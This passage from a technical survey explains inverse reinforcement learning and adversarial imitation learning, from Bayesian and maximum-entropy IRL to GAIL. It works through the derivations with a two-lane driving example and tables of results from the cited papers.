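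Sampling remained the bottleneck for Bayesian IRL. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the first sampling method for Bayesian IRL in continuous spaces. The method also scales better than PolicyWalk in discrete spaces. Newer methods such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still combine a prior with a model of the expert.

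### How far to trust the expert

With $\alpha = 0$ the formula describes someone who acts at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. The two-lane road shows what happens in between. Let $d = r_R - r_L$ be the difference between the two lanes' rewards. In either lane, the action that leads to the right lane is worth $d/2$ more than the other, so the expert takes it with probability

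$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha d/2}}.$$

Suppose the learner records four actions by the hesitant driver, who stays in the left lane once, switches, and then stays in the right lane twice. Three of the four actions lead to the right lane, so the likelihood is highest when the formula gives such actions a probability of 3/4. This happens at $d = 2\ln 3/\alpha$, which is 1.10 if $\alpha$ is 2 and 0.22 if $\alpha$ is 10. A larger $\alpha$ means the learner assumes a more reliable driver, so it has to infer a smaller difference between the lanes to explain the slip. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the difference goes to zero, which is the indifference that the linear programs of 2000 inferred.

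With a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1, the posterior probability that the driver prefers the right lane is about 75 per cent for $\alpha = 2$ and 86 per cent for $\alpha = 10$. A higher $\alpha$, meaning greater confidence in the driver, makes the direction of the preference more certain but its estimated size smaller.

The likelihood depends only on the product $\alpha d$, so we can't tell from the recording whether the driver is careful with a weak preference or careless with a strong one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the usual convention, which fixes $\alpha$ at 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units. This works as long as one value of $\alpha$ suits the whole data set. If a designer fixes both $\alpha$ and the range of rewards, the value of $\alpha$ matters, and *The Effect of Modeling Human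 Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating it is especially harmful.

The same formula is now standard for learning from people's choices between two answers written by a language model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that developers normally use one fixed value for rationality there too, and proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each judgement.

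### The least committed behaviour

Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar formula in 2008 from a different starting point. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature totals. Many behaviours meet that requirement, and they chose among them using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle selects the probability distribution with the highest entropy, $-\sum P\ln P$, among those that satisfy the known constraints. Entropy is highest when probability is spread evenly, so the selected distribution spreads probability over runs as evenly as the constraints allow.

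Suppose first that every action has a certain outcome. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the feature totals of a run $\tau$, and $\mu_E$ the average totals of the expert's runs. The learner maximises the entropy of $P(\tau)$, subject to matching $\mu_E$ and to the probabilities adding up to 1. With multipliers $w$ and $c$ for these two constraints, the function to maximise is

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau) + w\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi(\tau) - \mu_E\Big) + c\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

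Setting its derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $\ln P(\tau) = w\cdot\phi(\tau) + c - 1$, and so

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau')}.$$

The exponential form therefore follows from the principle. The multipliers $w$ act as reward weights. Runs with equal rewards are equally probable, and one more unit of reward makes a run about 2.7 times as probable.

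The remaining task is to find the weights that make the totals match. They are also the weights that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is $w\cdot\mu_E - \ln Z(w)$, and differentiating $\ln Z(w)$ gives the model's own average feature totals. The gradient is therefore

$$\mu_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau),$$

the expert's totals minus the learner's. If the expert drives fewer miles on local roads than the model predicts, the next step lowers the weight on local roads. Maximum margin planning uses almost the same update, except that it subtracts the totals of a single best plan, where this method subtracts an average over all runs. The log-likelihood has no false peaks, so small steps uphill lead to the best weights. There the gradient is zero, the totals match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

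A large map has too many possible runs to list, so Ziebart and colleagues sweep backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state. Each action's probability is its share of the sum at that state, and a forward sweep then gives the expected visits to each state. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published procedures compute the learner's totals only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. In their experiments, an exact procedure learned better rewards.

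### Whole routes or single turns

Ramachandran and Amir's model assigns probabilities to individual actions, while the maximum entropy model assigns them to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. The first turn leads either to route 3 or to a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. In the action-by-action model, both first turns have the same value, so route 3 gets a probability of 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In an action-by-action model, the probabilities can also change for the return trip on the same roads, and the best route may not be the most probable one.

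This criticism matters most if drivers compare complete routes. A driver who instead picks between two equally good roads at each junction produces the 50–25–25 split. The maximum entropy model also depends on how the map-maker counts routes, since dividing one road into two near-identical alternatives raises their combined probability.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on real drivers, using GPS traces they collected from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. They divided the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the others. Each of the road network's more than 300,000 segments was a state, and there were 900,000 possible transitions between them. The 22 features of a route were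 the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind.

Each method received the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the route. The maximum entropy model led on shared distance, and it also led on a stricter measure, the share of trips for which at least 90 per cent of the distance matched:

| Method | Trips matched |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 46.6% |
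| Action-by-action model, most likely route | 50.4% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route under its weights | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy model | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over maximum margin planning came from replacing the margin with either probability model, and comparing whole routes added about two more points. The maximum entropy model also gave the test routes almost three times the probability that the action-by-action model did, on a geometric average. Training was sped up by comparing each demonstrated route only with a smaller set of reasonably good ones.

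The experiment measured prediction, so it doesn't establish that the weights are the drivers' real preferences. Prediction was still useful. With Bayes' rule, the model can infer a driver's destination from the first part of the trip, which a margin method can't do because it assigns no probabilities.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

A road network is close to deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For tasks with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each run's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its transitions, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues later derived this form rigorously, as the distribution over runs closest to the environment's own dynamics that still matches the features, but the derivation doesn't make it a good description of a decision-maker.

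Gleave and Toyer show why with a small example. One road leads safely to a goal worth 1. A shortcut leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. Without discounting, the 2008 formula gives the safe route a weight of $e$, the successful shortcut $e/2$ and the failed shortcut $e^{-100}/2$, which is practically zero. It therefore predicts that the driver takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost always reaches the goal. In reality, the shortcut loses 49.5 on average. The formula treats the outcome of the gamble as if the driver could choose it for a small penalty, the logarithm of its probability.

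Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this flaw by changing which uncertainty the learner maximises. The entropy of a whole run has two parts, one from the expert's choices and one from the environment's randomness. Maximising their sum favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy includes only the choices, each given what the expert knows at that moment:

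$$H(\pi) = E\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\ln\pi(a_t|s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

Maximising it while matching the expert's feature expectations leads to a policy that the learner can compute recursively:

$$Q(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum turns this recursion into value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy. The recursion averages over outcomes before it exponentiates, so the shortcut now has a value of −49.5 and the expert almost never takes it. The gradient is still the expert's totals minus the learner's. In a deterministic environment, all the entropy comes from the choices, so the two versions agree if there is no discounting. The adversarial methods of 2016 developed from this optimisation problem and its dual.

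Another difference from Ramachandran and Amir's formula is that the causal model's recursion accounts for the expert's later randomness in $Q$. Their $Q^*$ assumes perfect behaviour after the current action, even though the same expert will keep making mistakes. Rawat and Rust describe Ramachandran and Amir's formula as a model of optimisation error, and the causal model as optimal behaviour by someone whose objective includes a bonus for randomness.

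A third reading, from Rust's bus-engine study, is that the expert acts optimally on information missing from the records. Rust's model gives the same choice probabilities, so the recordings can't show whether an expert was careless or knew something that the learner didn't. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) extends the connection to a model that transport researchers use for route choice.

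Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy 100-step attempts to hover as demonstrations. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller, because no reward made the noisy flights optimal. The controller that was optimal for the causal model's inferred reward did better than the demonstrations. In another test, three agents chased and avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, and the causal model predicted their moves consistently better than a model of the 2008 type did.

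### The hesitant driver as a soft-optimal expert

On the two-lane road, the driver can reach the same two destinations from either lane, so $V(R) - V(L)$ equals the reward difference $d$. The recursion then gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d/2})$ that the driver heads for the right lane from either lane, the same as in Ramachandran and Amir's model with $\alpha = 1$.

The learner has to match the hesitant driver's totals of (4/3, 2/3). Every run starts in the left lane, and the discounts of all later steps add up to 1, so the learner must be in the right lane with probability 2/3 at each later step. This requires $e^{d/2} = 2$, or

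$$d = 2\ln 2 \approx 1.39.$$

The linear programs of 2000 and the final round of Abbeel and Ng's loop both gave this driver equal rewards for the lanes. The new method infers that the driver prefers the right lane, as most observers would.

The policy is less faithful, because in the right lane the learner goes back to the left with probability 1/3 at each step, which the hesitant driver never does. A driver who swerves at every step has the same lane totals as the hesitant driver, so the least committed policy is a compromise between the two.

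Ziebart and colleagues prove that such hedging is optimal in the worst case. Suppose a predictor incurs a loss of $-\ln p$ whenever it gave probability $p$ to the action that the expert then took. The maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case expected loss over all experts with the given totals. Here its discounted loss is $\tfrac43\ln\tfrac32 + \tfrac23\ln 3 \approx 1.27$, whether the expert hesitates or swerves. A predictor that copied the hesitant driver's policy would have a loss of only 0.92 on that driver, but its loss would be infinite the first time a swerving driver left the right lane.

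As with Abbeel and Ng's method, this matters if the true reward also penalises lane changes, because the learner's discounted total of lane changes is 10/9 and the driver's is 2/3. If the designer adds lane changes to the features, only the hesitant driver's own policy matches all the totals. The exponential formula can't reproduce that policy exactly, because it gives every action a positive probability and the driver never leaves the right lane. The weights would therefore grow without limit as the learner approached the driver's policy. For simplicity, the 2010 theorem assumes that the policy gives every action a positive probability. When it doesn't, Ziebart and colleagues suggest matching the totals only approximately.

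A learner can also discard the random policy and optimise the inferred reward. It then switches to the right lane at once and stays there, earning 1 against the driver's 2/3 if the right lane is worth 1 and the left 0. But this gives up the guarantee. If the driver actually valued the left lane, the random policy would still match the driver's return of 4/3, while the optimising learner would earn only 1.

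### Good driving on a poor route

A soft-optimal expert rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, but some competent people make them regularly. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, describe a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a needlessly long route. The maximum entropy model compares this route with every other one, so under this model the driver must dislike something about the shorter route.

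Levine and Koltun require only that no small change to the demonstrated actions would improve them. They start from the same exponential formula but approximate the total reward around the demonstration by a quadratic function, so that distant alternatives drop out of the comparison. With a single continuous action, let $g$ be the slope of the total reward at the demonstrated action and $h$ the rate at which the reward curves downwards there. The approximate log-likelihood is

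$$-\frac{g^2}{2h} + \frac12\ln\frac{h}{2\pi}.$$

The likelihood is high when the demonstration lies close to a sharp peak. With many actions, $g$ becomes a vector and $h$ a matrix. The learner never has to plan, because it uses only the slopes and curvatures along the demonstrated path.

In one test, an agent moved on a plane where the reward had one peak surrounded by four pits. Each method learned from paths that were either globally or only locally optimal. Levine and Koltun then optimised each inferred reward from 32 new starting points and measured how much true reward the resulting paths lost. Their method approached the correct behaviour with both kinds of demonstration. The maximum entropy method did not do so with locally optimal paths, however many it received, although dividing the plane into a grid also handicapped it. On a simulated robot arm with more than two links, the grid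 became too large to compute, while Levine and Koltun's method still worked.

People also drove in a simulator with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes, providing sixteen 13-second examples of three driving styles. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour, against 158.2 for separate human runs from the same starting positions. The learned tailgater matched less closely, averaging 97.5 kilometres per hour against the human's 115.3, and it never drove just in front of another car, though the person sometimes did.

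Because this method ignores distant alternatives, when a demonstration is the best route overall, it learns less from it than a method that compares whole routes would. It also requires a deterministic task of fixed length and features that change smoothly.

### One reward and one pattern of mistakes

These methods did not assume a perfect expert, and Levine and Koltun's did not even assume that the expert picks roughly the right route. But the learner still needed a model of how actions change the world, and it still looked for a single reward to explain all the demonstrations. In 2012, Michini and How wrote in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that searching for one reward required a lot of computation, and proposed dividing the recorded behavior into groups, each with a simpler reward.

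The 2008 and 2010 models also required the designer to choose the features. One version of Levine and Koltun's method uses a flexible non-linear function of the features as the reward, so it could learn the robot arm's reward from only the position of the arm's tip. Gleave and Toyer point out that the causal model can also be trained with a non-linear reward. The argument from matching feature totals then no longer holds, but the method seems to work well in practice.

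The most consequential assumption is that mistakes follow the formula, which the hesitant driver's do not. On the two-lane road, the formula implies the same error rate in both lanes, but this driver errs half the time in the left lane and never in the right. Ramachandran and Amir's method counts every recorded action equally, so its answer depends on when the recording stops. Because the driver lingers only once on average before switching, a longer recording tends to have a smaller share of mistakes. With one mistake in ten actions, the best-fitting reward difference is $2\ln 9/\alpha$, or about $4.4/\alpha$. With one in a hundred, it is about $9.2/\alpha$, although the driver's preference is the same.

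## Adversarial training, 2016: matching everything the expert does

The probability models assumed less about the expert's competence, but most of them still needed hand-picked features and a model of how actions change the world. Two papers from Stanford, published about a month apart, removed these requirements. In May, *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) trained neural networks to imitate an expert without a planner. In June, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which replaces the designer's features with a classifier that learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains a policy to make the two indistinguishable.

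### Learning a policy without a planner

Ho and colleagues keep the objective of Syed and Schapire's game, in which the learner minimises its worst shortfall, but allow any class $\mathcal{C}$ of rewards:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{R\in\mathcal{C}}\;\big[J_R(\pi_E) - J_R(\pi)\big].$$

If this is zero or less, the learner is at least as good as the expert on the true reward, provided that reward is in the class. As before, the expert may be good or bad.

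Ho and colleagues contrast this with IRL, which assumes that the expert is optimal. In their view, this assumption helps a learner generalise to states missing from the recordings, because it narrows down the policies the expert could be following, but it also means that checking each guess at the reward usually requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

Their algorithm never solves one. The policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and each round changes these parameters slightly. The learner finds the reward $R^*$ under which it trails the expert the most, and then moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises its own return under $R^*$:

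$$\nabla_\theta J_{R^*}(\pi_\theta) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return under $R^*$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy. The update shifts probability towards actions with higher $Q$. The learner estimates these values by adding up rewards along its own runs, so it must be able to act in the environment but doesn't need the transition probabilities.

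With linear rewards and a limit of 1 on the Euclidean length of the weights, a formula gives the worst reward directly:

$$w^* = \frac{\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)}{\|\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\|_2}.$$

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 projection method uses the same direction, but it computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to a mixture, while the new algorithm adjusts a single policy. Suppose the expert is the hesitant driver, and the learner starts out almost never leaving the left lane. The weights are again about −0.71 for the left lane and +0.71 for the right, so the learner leaves the left lane slightly more often and then recomputes the weights. If it always stays in the right lane once there, it ends up leaving the left lane with probability 1/2 per step, as the driver does. The projection method would instead mix a policy that never leaves with one that leaves immediately.

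Gradients estimated from a limited number of runs are noisy, so Ho and colleagues built a second version on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. The worst-case weights change as the policy changes, so the learner recomputes them throughout each update, using runs it already has. An update took 8 to 9 seconds, about as long as in ordinary TRPO.

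Improving a policy in small steps can lead to one that no small change would improve, even if a very different policy would do better. To see how much this matters, Ho and colleagues compared their simpler version with LPAL, the 2008 linear program, which finds the best solution overall. On 64 by 64 grids, their policies performed at least 98 per cent as well as LPAL's. On a grid with 65,536 states, training took about 4 minutes, against an average of 10 for LPAL. The algorithm computed its gradients exactly from a known model, so these tests show that the local solutions were good but not that the method can work without a model.

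The driving experiment did test that. It used Levine and Koltun's simulator, but the learner saw only what sensors on the car could detect. Ninety rangefinders measured the distance to the road edges and to other cars, and with the car's own motion over five time steps this made 610 numbers. Levine and Koltun's method had the full state of the road and a model of the dynamics. The average speeds, in kilometres per hour, were:

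| Style | Person | Levine and Koltun | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.2 | 158.1 | 147.8 |
| Evasive | 149.5 | 150.1 | 110.4 |
| Tailgating | 115.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 |

Ho and colleagues describe their learner's driving as similar to the demonstrations both in character and in numbers. The numbers match only loosely for the evasive style, where the learner drove 26 per cent slower than the person.

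All these experiments used weighted sums of chosen features as rewards. The paper ends by suggesting a much larger class of rewards that could tell apart any two patterns of visits to states and actions, because a learner that did well against it would have to imitate the expert exactly.

### What inferring a reward accomplishes

Ho and Ermon began by asking which policy a learner ends up with when it uses IRL to infer a reward from the expert's behaviour and then optimises that reward.

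They used the maximum causal entropy version of IRL and allowed any function of state and action as a reward. So much freedom invites overfitting, so they added a penalty $\psi(R)$ that the designer chooses. The inference step solves

$$\max_R\;\Big\{J_R(\pi_E) - \max_\pi\big[J_R(\pi)+H(\pi)\big] - \psi(R)\Big\},$$

where $H$ is the causal entropy. The reinforcement learning step then finds the policy that maximises $J_R(\pi)+H(\pi)$ for the inferred reward. Ho and Ermon prove that this policy is also the solution of a problem in which nobody has to infer a reward first:

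$$\min_\pi\;\psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi) - H(\pi), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_R\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)R(s,a)-\psi(R)\Big].$$

The convex conjugate $\psi^*$ of the reward penalty $\psi$ measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's. The designer's choice of $\psi$ therefore determines which differences in behaviour count, and by how much.

The argument is easiest to follow when the penalty is constant and so has no effect. It starts with the problem of finding the occupancy measure with the highest causal entropy, subject to the constraint that it equals the expert's at every state-action pair.

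1. Each policy has one occupancy measure and each occupancy measure has one policy, as Syed, Bowling and Schapire proved in 2008. The learner can therefore search over occupancy measures instead of policies. They form a convex set, because the flow constraints are linear.
2. Give each constraint a multiplier $R(s,a)$. The function to study is then $H(\rho)+\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,(\rho(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a))$. Maximising it over $\rho$ and then minimising over $R$ is exactly the IRL problem, so the inferred reward is the set of multipliers.
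3. The entropy is a strictly concave function of $\rho$, which means that an average of two different occupancy measures has more entropy than their average entropy. Given the best multipliers, there is therefore only one best $\rho$, and it also solves the original problem.
4. The reinforcement learning step finds this $\rho$. But the constraints allow only one answer, the expert's own occupancy measure.

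Inferring a reward and then optimising it therefore returns the expert's policy, at least in the states the expert visits. The proof for other penalties uses the same idea. The best reward and the best policy form a saddle point, where neither can improve while the other stays fixed. IRL finds the reward at that point, and reinforcement learning finds the policy.

Ho and Ermon interpret the older method, which alternates between guessing a reward and solving for a policy, as solving this matching problem through its Lagrange multipliers. That method requires running reinforcement learning for every guess.

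If the reward is unrestricted, assuming a soft-optimal expert hardly restricts the expert's behaviour. The reward $R(s,a)=\ln\pi_E(a|s)$, the logarithm of the expert's action probability, explains any behaviour. Under this reward, every state has a value of zero in the 2010 recursion, and the soft-optimal policy is the expert's policy, however poor. For the hesitant driver, the reward is −0.69 for either action in the left lane, 0 for staying in the right lane, and minus infinity for leaving the right lane, which the driver never does. Strictly speaking, the IRL problem then has no solution, because a finite reward can bring the learner's policy as close to the driver's as desired but cannot make the two equal.

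### Reward classes as distances

Matching the expert exactly is impractical. In a large environment, a finite set of recordings leaves out most state-action pairs, and the learner would have to avoid all the missing pairs. The problem would also have one constraint for each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon therefore looked for penalties that tolerate small differences.

Some of these penalties lead back to earlier methods. If $\psi$ is zero for rewards in a class $\mathcal{C}$ and infinite for all others, then $\psi^*$ is the learner's worst shortfall over the class, which is the apprenticeship objective again. When the class contains weighted sums of features with a Euclidean length of at most 1, the worst weights point along the difference in feature expectations:

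$$\max_{\|w\|_2\le1} w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\big) = \|\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\|_2.$$

This is the distance that Abbeel and Ng made small in 2004. When the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the worst choice puts all the weight on one feature:

$$\max_{w}\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi)\big) = \max_i\big[\mu_i(\pi_E)-\mu_i(\pi)\big],$$

which is the objective of the 2007 and 2008 methods, MWAL and LPAL. The theorem's version of each method also includes the entropy term, which matters less and less as the designer multiplies all the rewards in the class by a larger number.

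The last column of the table gives each quantity for the case where the expert is the hesitant driver and the learner switches to the right lane at once. The 2004 row uses one feature per lane. The row for MWAL and LPAL uses the two features from the earlier example, both of which favour the right lane.

| Allowed rewards | What the learner minimises | Method | Two-lane value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features, length of weights at most 1 | Distance between feature expectations | Abbeel and Ng | 0.47 |
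| Weighted features, non-negative weights adding up to 1 | Largest shortfall on any feature | MWAL, LPAL | −0.33 |
| Any reward, no penalty | Any difference in occupancy is forbidden | Exact matching | infinite |
| Any positive reward, with a penalty based on the expert's data | Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures | GAIL | 0.53 |

The negative value means that the learner outperforms the driver under every reward in the class. The other rows cannot have negative values. The 2004 class contains the negative of each of its rewards, so a learner that outperforms the expert under one reward does worse under another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, is never below zero. MWAL's designer rules out rewards that would count an improvement as a loss, while GAIL's rules out almost none, so any departure from the expert counts against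 the learner.

Ho and Ermon argue for the larger class of rewards because a learner restricted to a small class will not reproduce the expert's behaviour if no reward in that class explains it well. Linear classes therefore work only with very carefully designed features.

### From a penalty to a classifier

The method in the fourth row of the table uses an idea from image generation. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether a given image is real or generated. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator mistakes its images for real ones. When the discriminator can do no better than chance, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

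Ho and Ermon found a penalty that turns IRL into this kind of training. Rewards must be positive, and the penalty adds up

$$R(s,a)-\ln\big(1-e^{-R(s,a)}\big)$$

over the expert's discounted visits. It rises without limit as the reward for something the expert does approaches zero, and it is smallest when that reward is $\ln 2$. Putting this penalty into the formula for $\psi^*$ cancels part of the expert's term and leaves

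$$\max_R\;\sum_{s,a}\Big[-\rho_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\ln\big(1-e^{-R(s,a)}\big)\Big].$$

Now write $D(s,a)=e^{-R(s,a)}$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$\max_D\;\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\ln D(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\ln\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is the usual objective for training a binary classifier. $D(s,a)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The reward is $R=-\ln D$, so the learner gets a higher reward for pairs that look more like the expert's.

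Setting the derivative to zero for each pair gives the best possible discriminator,

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}.$$

Let $m$ be the average of the two occupancy measures. With this $D$, the objective equals

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\ln\frac{\rho_\pi}{m}+\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}\ln\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}}{m}-\frac{2\ln2}{1-\gamma}.$$

The two sums together equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it, and the last term is a constant. The divergence is zero only if the learner and the expert have identical occupancy measures, in which case the learner's return equals the expert's under every reward.

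In large environments, nobody can compute the occupancy measures, so GAIL uses a neural network for the discriminator and another for the policy. It starts with both at random and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, raising $D$ on the learner's pairs and lowering it on the expert's.
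3. Give each of the learner's pairs a reward of $-\ln D(s,a)$, and estimate the value of each action from the rewards that follow it.
4. Change the policy by one TRPO step to increase its return under this reward, plus $\lambda$ times its causal entropy.

The learner needs the expert's actions as well as the states, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method could work from states alone. Adversarial training does not require choosing features, solving a planning problem, or collecting more demonstrations from the expert after the initial set.

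The designer sets $\lambda$, the weight on the entropy term, and Ho and Ermon set it to zero in eight of their nine test tasks. The entropy term came from the model of a soft-optimal expert. Without it, the algorithm has no model of how the expert makes mistakes and only reduces the difference between the learner's behaviour and the expert's.

### Pushed back towards hesitation

On the two-lane road, suppose the true reward is 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left. The learner starts out driving perfectly. It switches to the right lane at once and stays there, so it earns 1, while the hesitant driver earns 2/3.

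The learner makes one discounted visit to "left lane, switch" and one to "right lane, stay". The driver makes 2/3 of a visit to each of these and to "left lane, stay". The best discriminator therefore gives each of the learner's pairs a probability of $1/(1+2/3)=0.6$ of coming from the learner, for a reward of 0.51. The probability for "left lane, stay" is 0, because only the driver does that, so its reward is unlimited. A neural network would produce a large finite number instead. Either way, the learner gets more reward by staying in the left lane.

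The rewards change as the learner does. If it leaves the left lane with probability $p$ at each step and never returns, they are:

| $p$ | Reward for staying in the left lane | Reward for leaving it, or for staying in the right lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.99 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The learner gains by matching the driver's hesitation more closely, whether that means hesitating more or moving over sooner. These two incentives balance at $p=0.5$, the driver's own habit, where the learner's true return has fallen from 1 to 2/3.

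Copying the driver's hesitation is a fault if the driver was indecisive, but not if the driver was waiting for a gap in traffic that the model leaves out. The recordings can't show which it was, and GAIL copies the delay either way. Later researchers tried to fix this for demonstrations of mixed quality.

The discriminator can distinguish the hesitant driver from one who swerves at every step, even though their lane totals don't show the difference. The hesitant driver never leaves the right lane, so when a swerving learner leaves it, the best discriminator attributes that action to the learner with certainty. The learner's reward for the action is then $-\ln1=0$, the lowest possible. The designer doesn't have to think of including lane changes as a feature for this to work.

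At the balance point, every state-action pair the driver uses has the same reward, $\ln2\approx0.69$. This describes what the driver wants no better than the constant rewards that were a problem for the linear programs of 2000. GAIL's reward is useful during training because it shows where the learner still differs from the expert. Other adversarial methods return a reward that a learner can reuse.

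### An earlier comparison with a classifier

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already described Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method as a zero-sum game between a learner and a classifier. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a copy of a post from Christiano's blog, explains the method's loop with three characters. Hugh is the expert. Eva, who stands for the support vector machine, looks for a classifier that separates Hugh's behaviour from every policy found so far. Arthur, the reinforcement learning algorithm, then looks for a policy that this classifier mistakes for Hugh's. The classifier's score is what Abbeel and Ng call a reward function.

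The post is undated, but it compares the 2004 method with a proposal that Christiano had made recently. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes that proposal as an extension of either GANs or Abbeel and Ng's method. The reference list in Taylor et al. (2016) dates the proposal to 19 September 2015, so the comparison probably dates from that autumn, more than half a year before GAIL. Christiano ran no experiments. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, also undated, Christiano wanted to see neural networks replace the support vector machine and knew of no work that had tried it.

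Christiano also writes in the Arbital post that the 2004 method will never outperform the expert and "will reproduce every linearly measurable quirk of the expert's demonstration", which is the limit the two-lane example shows. GAIL's discriminator isn't restricted to linear measurements, so its learner has to reproduce other quirks as well.

Christiano warned that training a classifier only against the learner's latest policy could make the learner cycle between policies. On the two-lane road, a learner with $p=0.9$ that fully optimised its current reward would stay in the left lane forever, and the next discriminator would then reward it for moving back to the right. Abbeel and Ng prevent this by comparing the expert with every earlier policy. GAIL trains its discriminator on runs of the current policy, but it takes small steps, which make such swings less likely. Ho and Ermon prove which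 policy is best, but not that the alternating steps reach it.

Trouble also arises when the learner can't do something the expert can. Christiano's example is a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may learn to identify the human by the stars. The learner then tries to collect stars it can't get and scores very few points, although it could have matched the human's score in other ways. A very skilled expert may therefore be a worse model than a less skilled one whose methods the learner can reproduce. Christiano suggested that the demonstrators study the classifier and change how they do the task, so that they still succeed but in a way the learner could copy.

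### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic small problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six used a physics simulator and ranged from Reacher, in which a simple arm must touch a target, to Humanoid, in which a body with 17 controls must walk. The expert for each task was a policy trained with TRPO on the true reward.

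The learners received only about 50 state-action pairs of the expert's behaviour per run. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two methods from the May paper, one for each of the linear reward classes. All the policies were neural networks of the same size.

The following table shows average scores for the six physics tasks, scaled so that a policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 100. Each cell gives the result with the fewest expert runs, then the result with the most.

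| Task | Expert runs | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4, 25 | −4, 84 | 101, 108 |
| Hopper | 4, 25 | 1, 95 | 101, 100 |
| Walker | 4, 25 | 0, 24 | 73, 102 |
| Ant | 4, 25 | 39, 77 | 76, 98 |
| Humanoid | 80, 240 | 13, 59 | 107, 108 |
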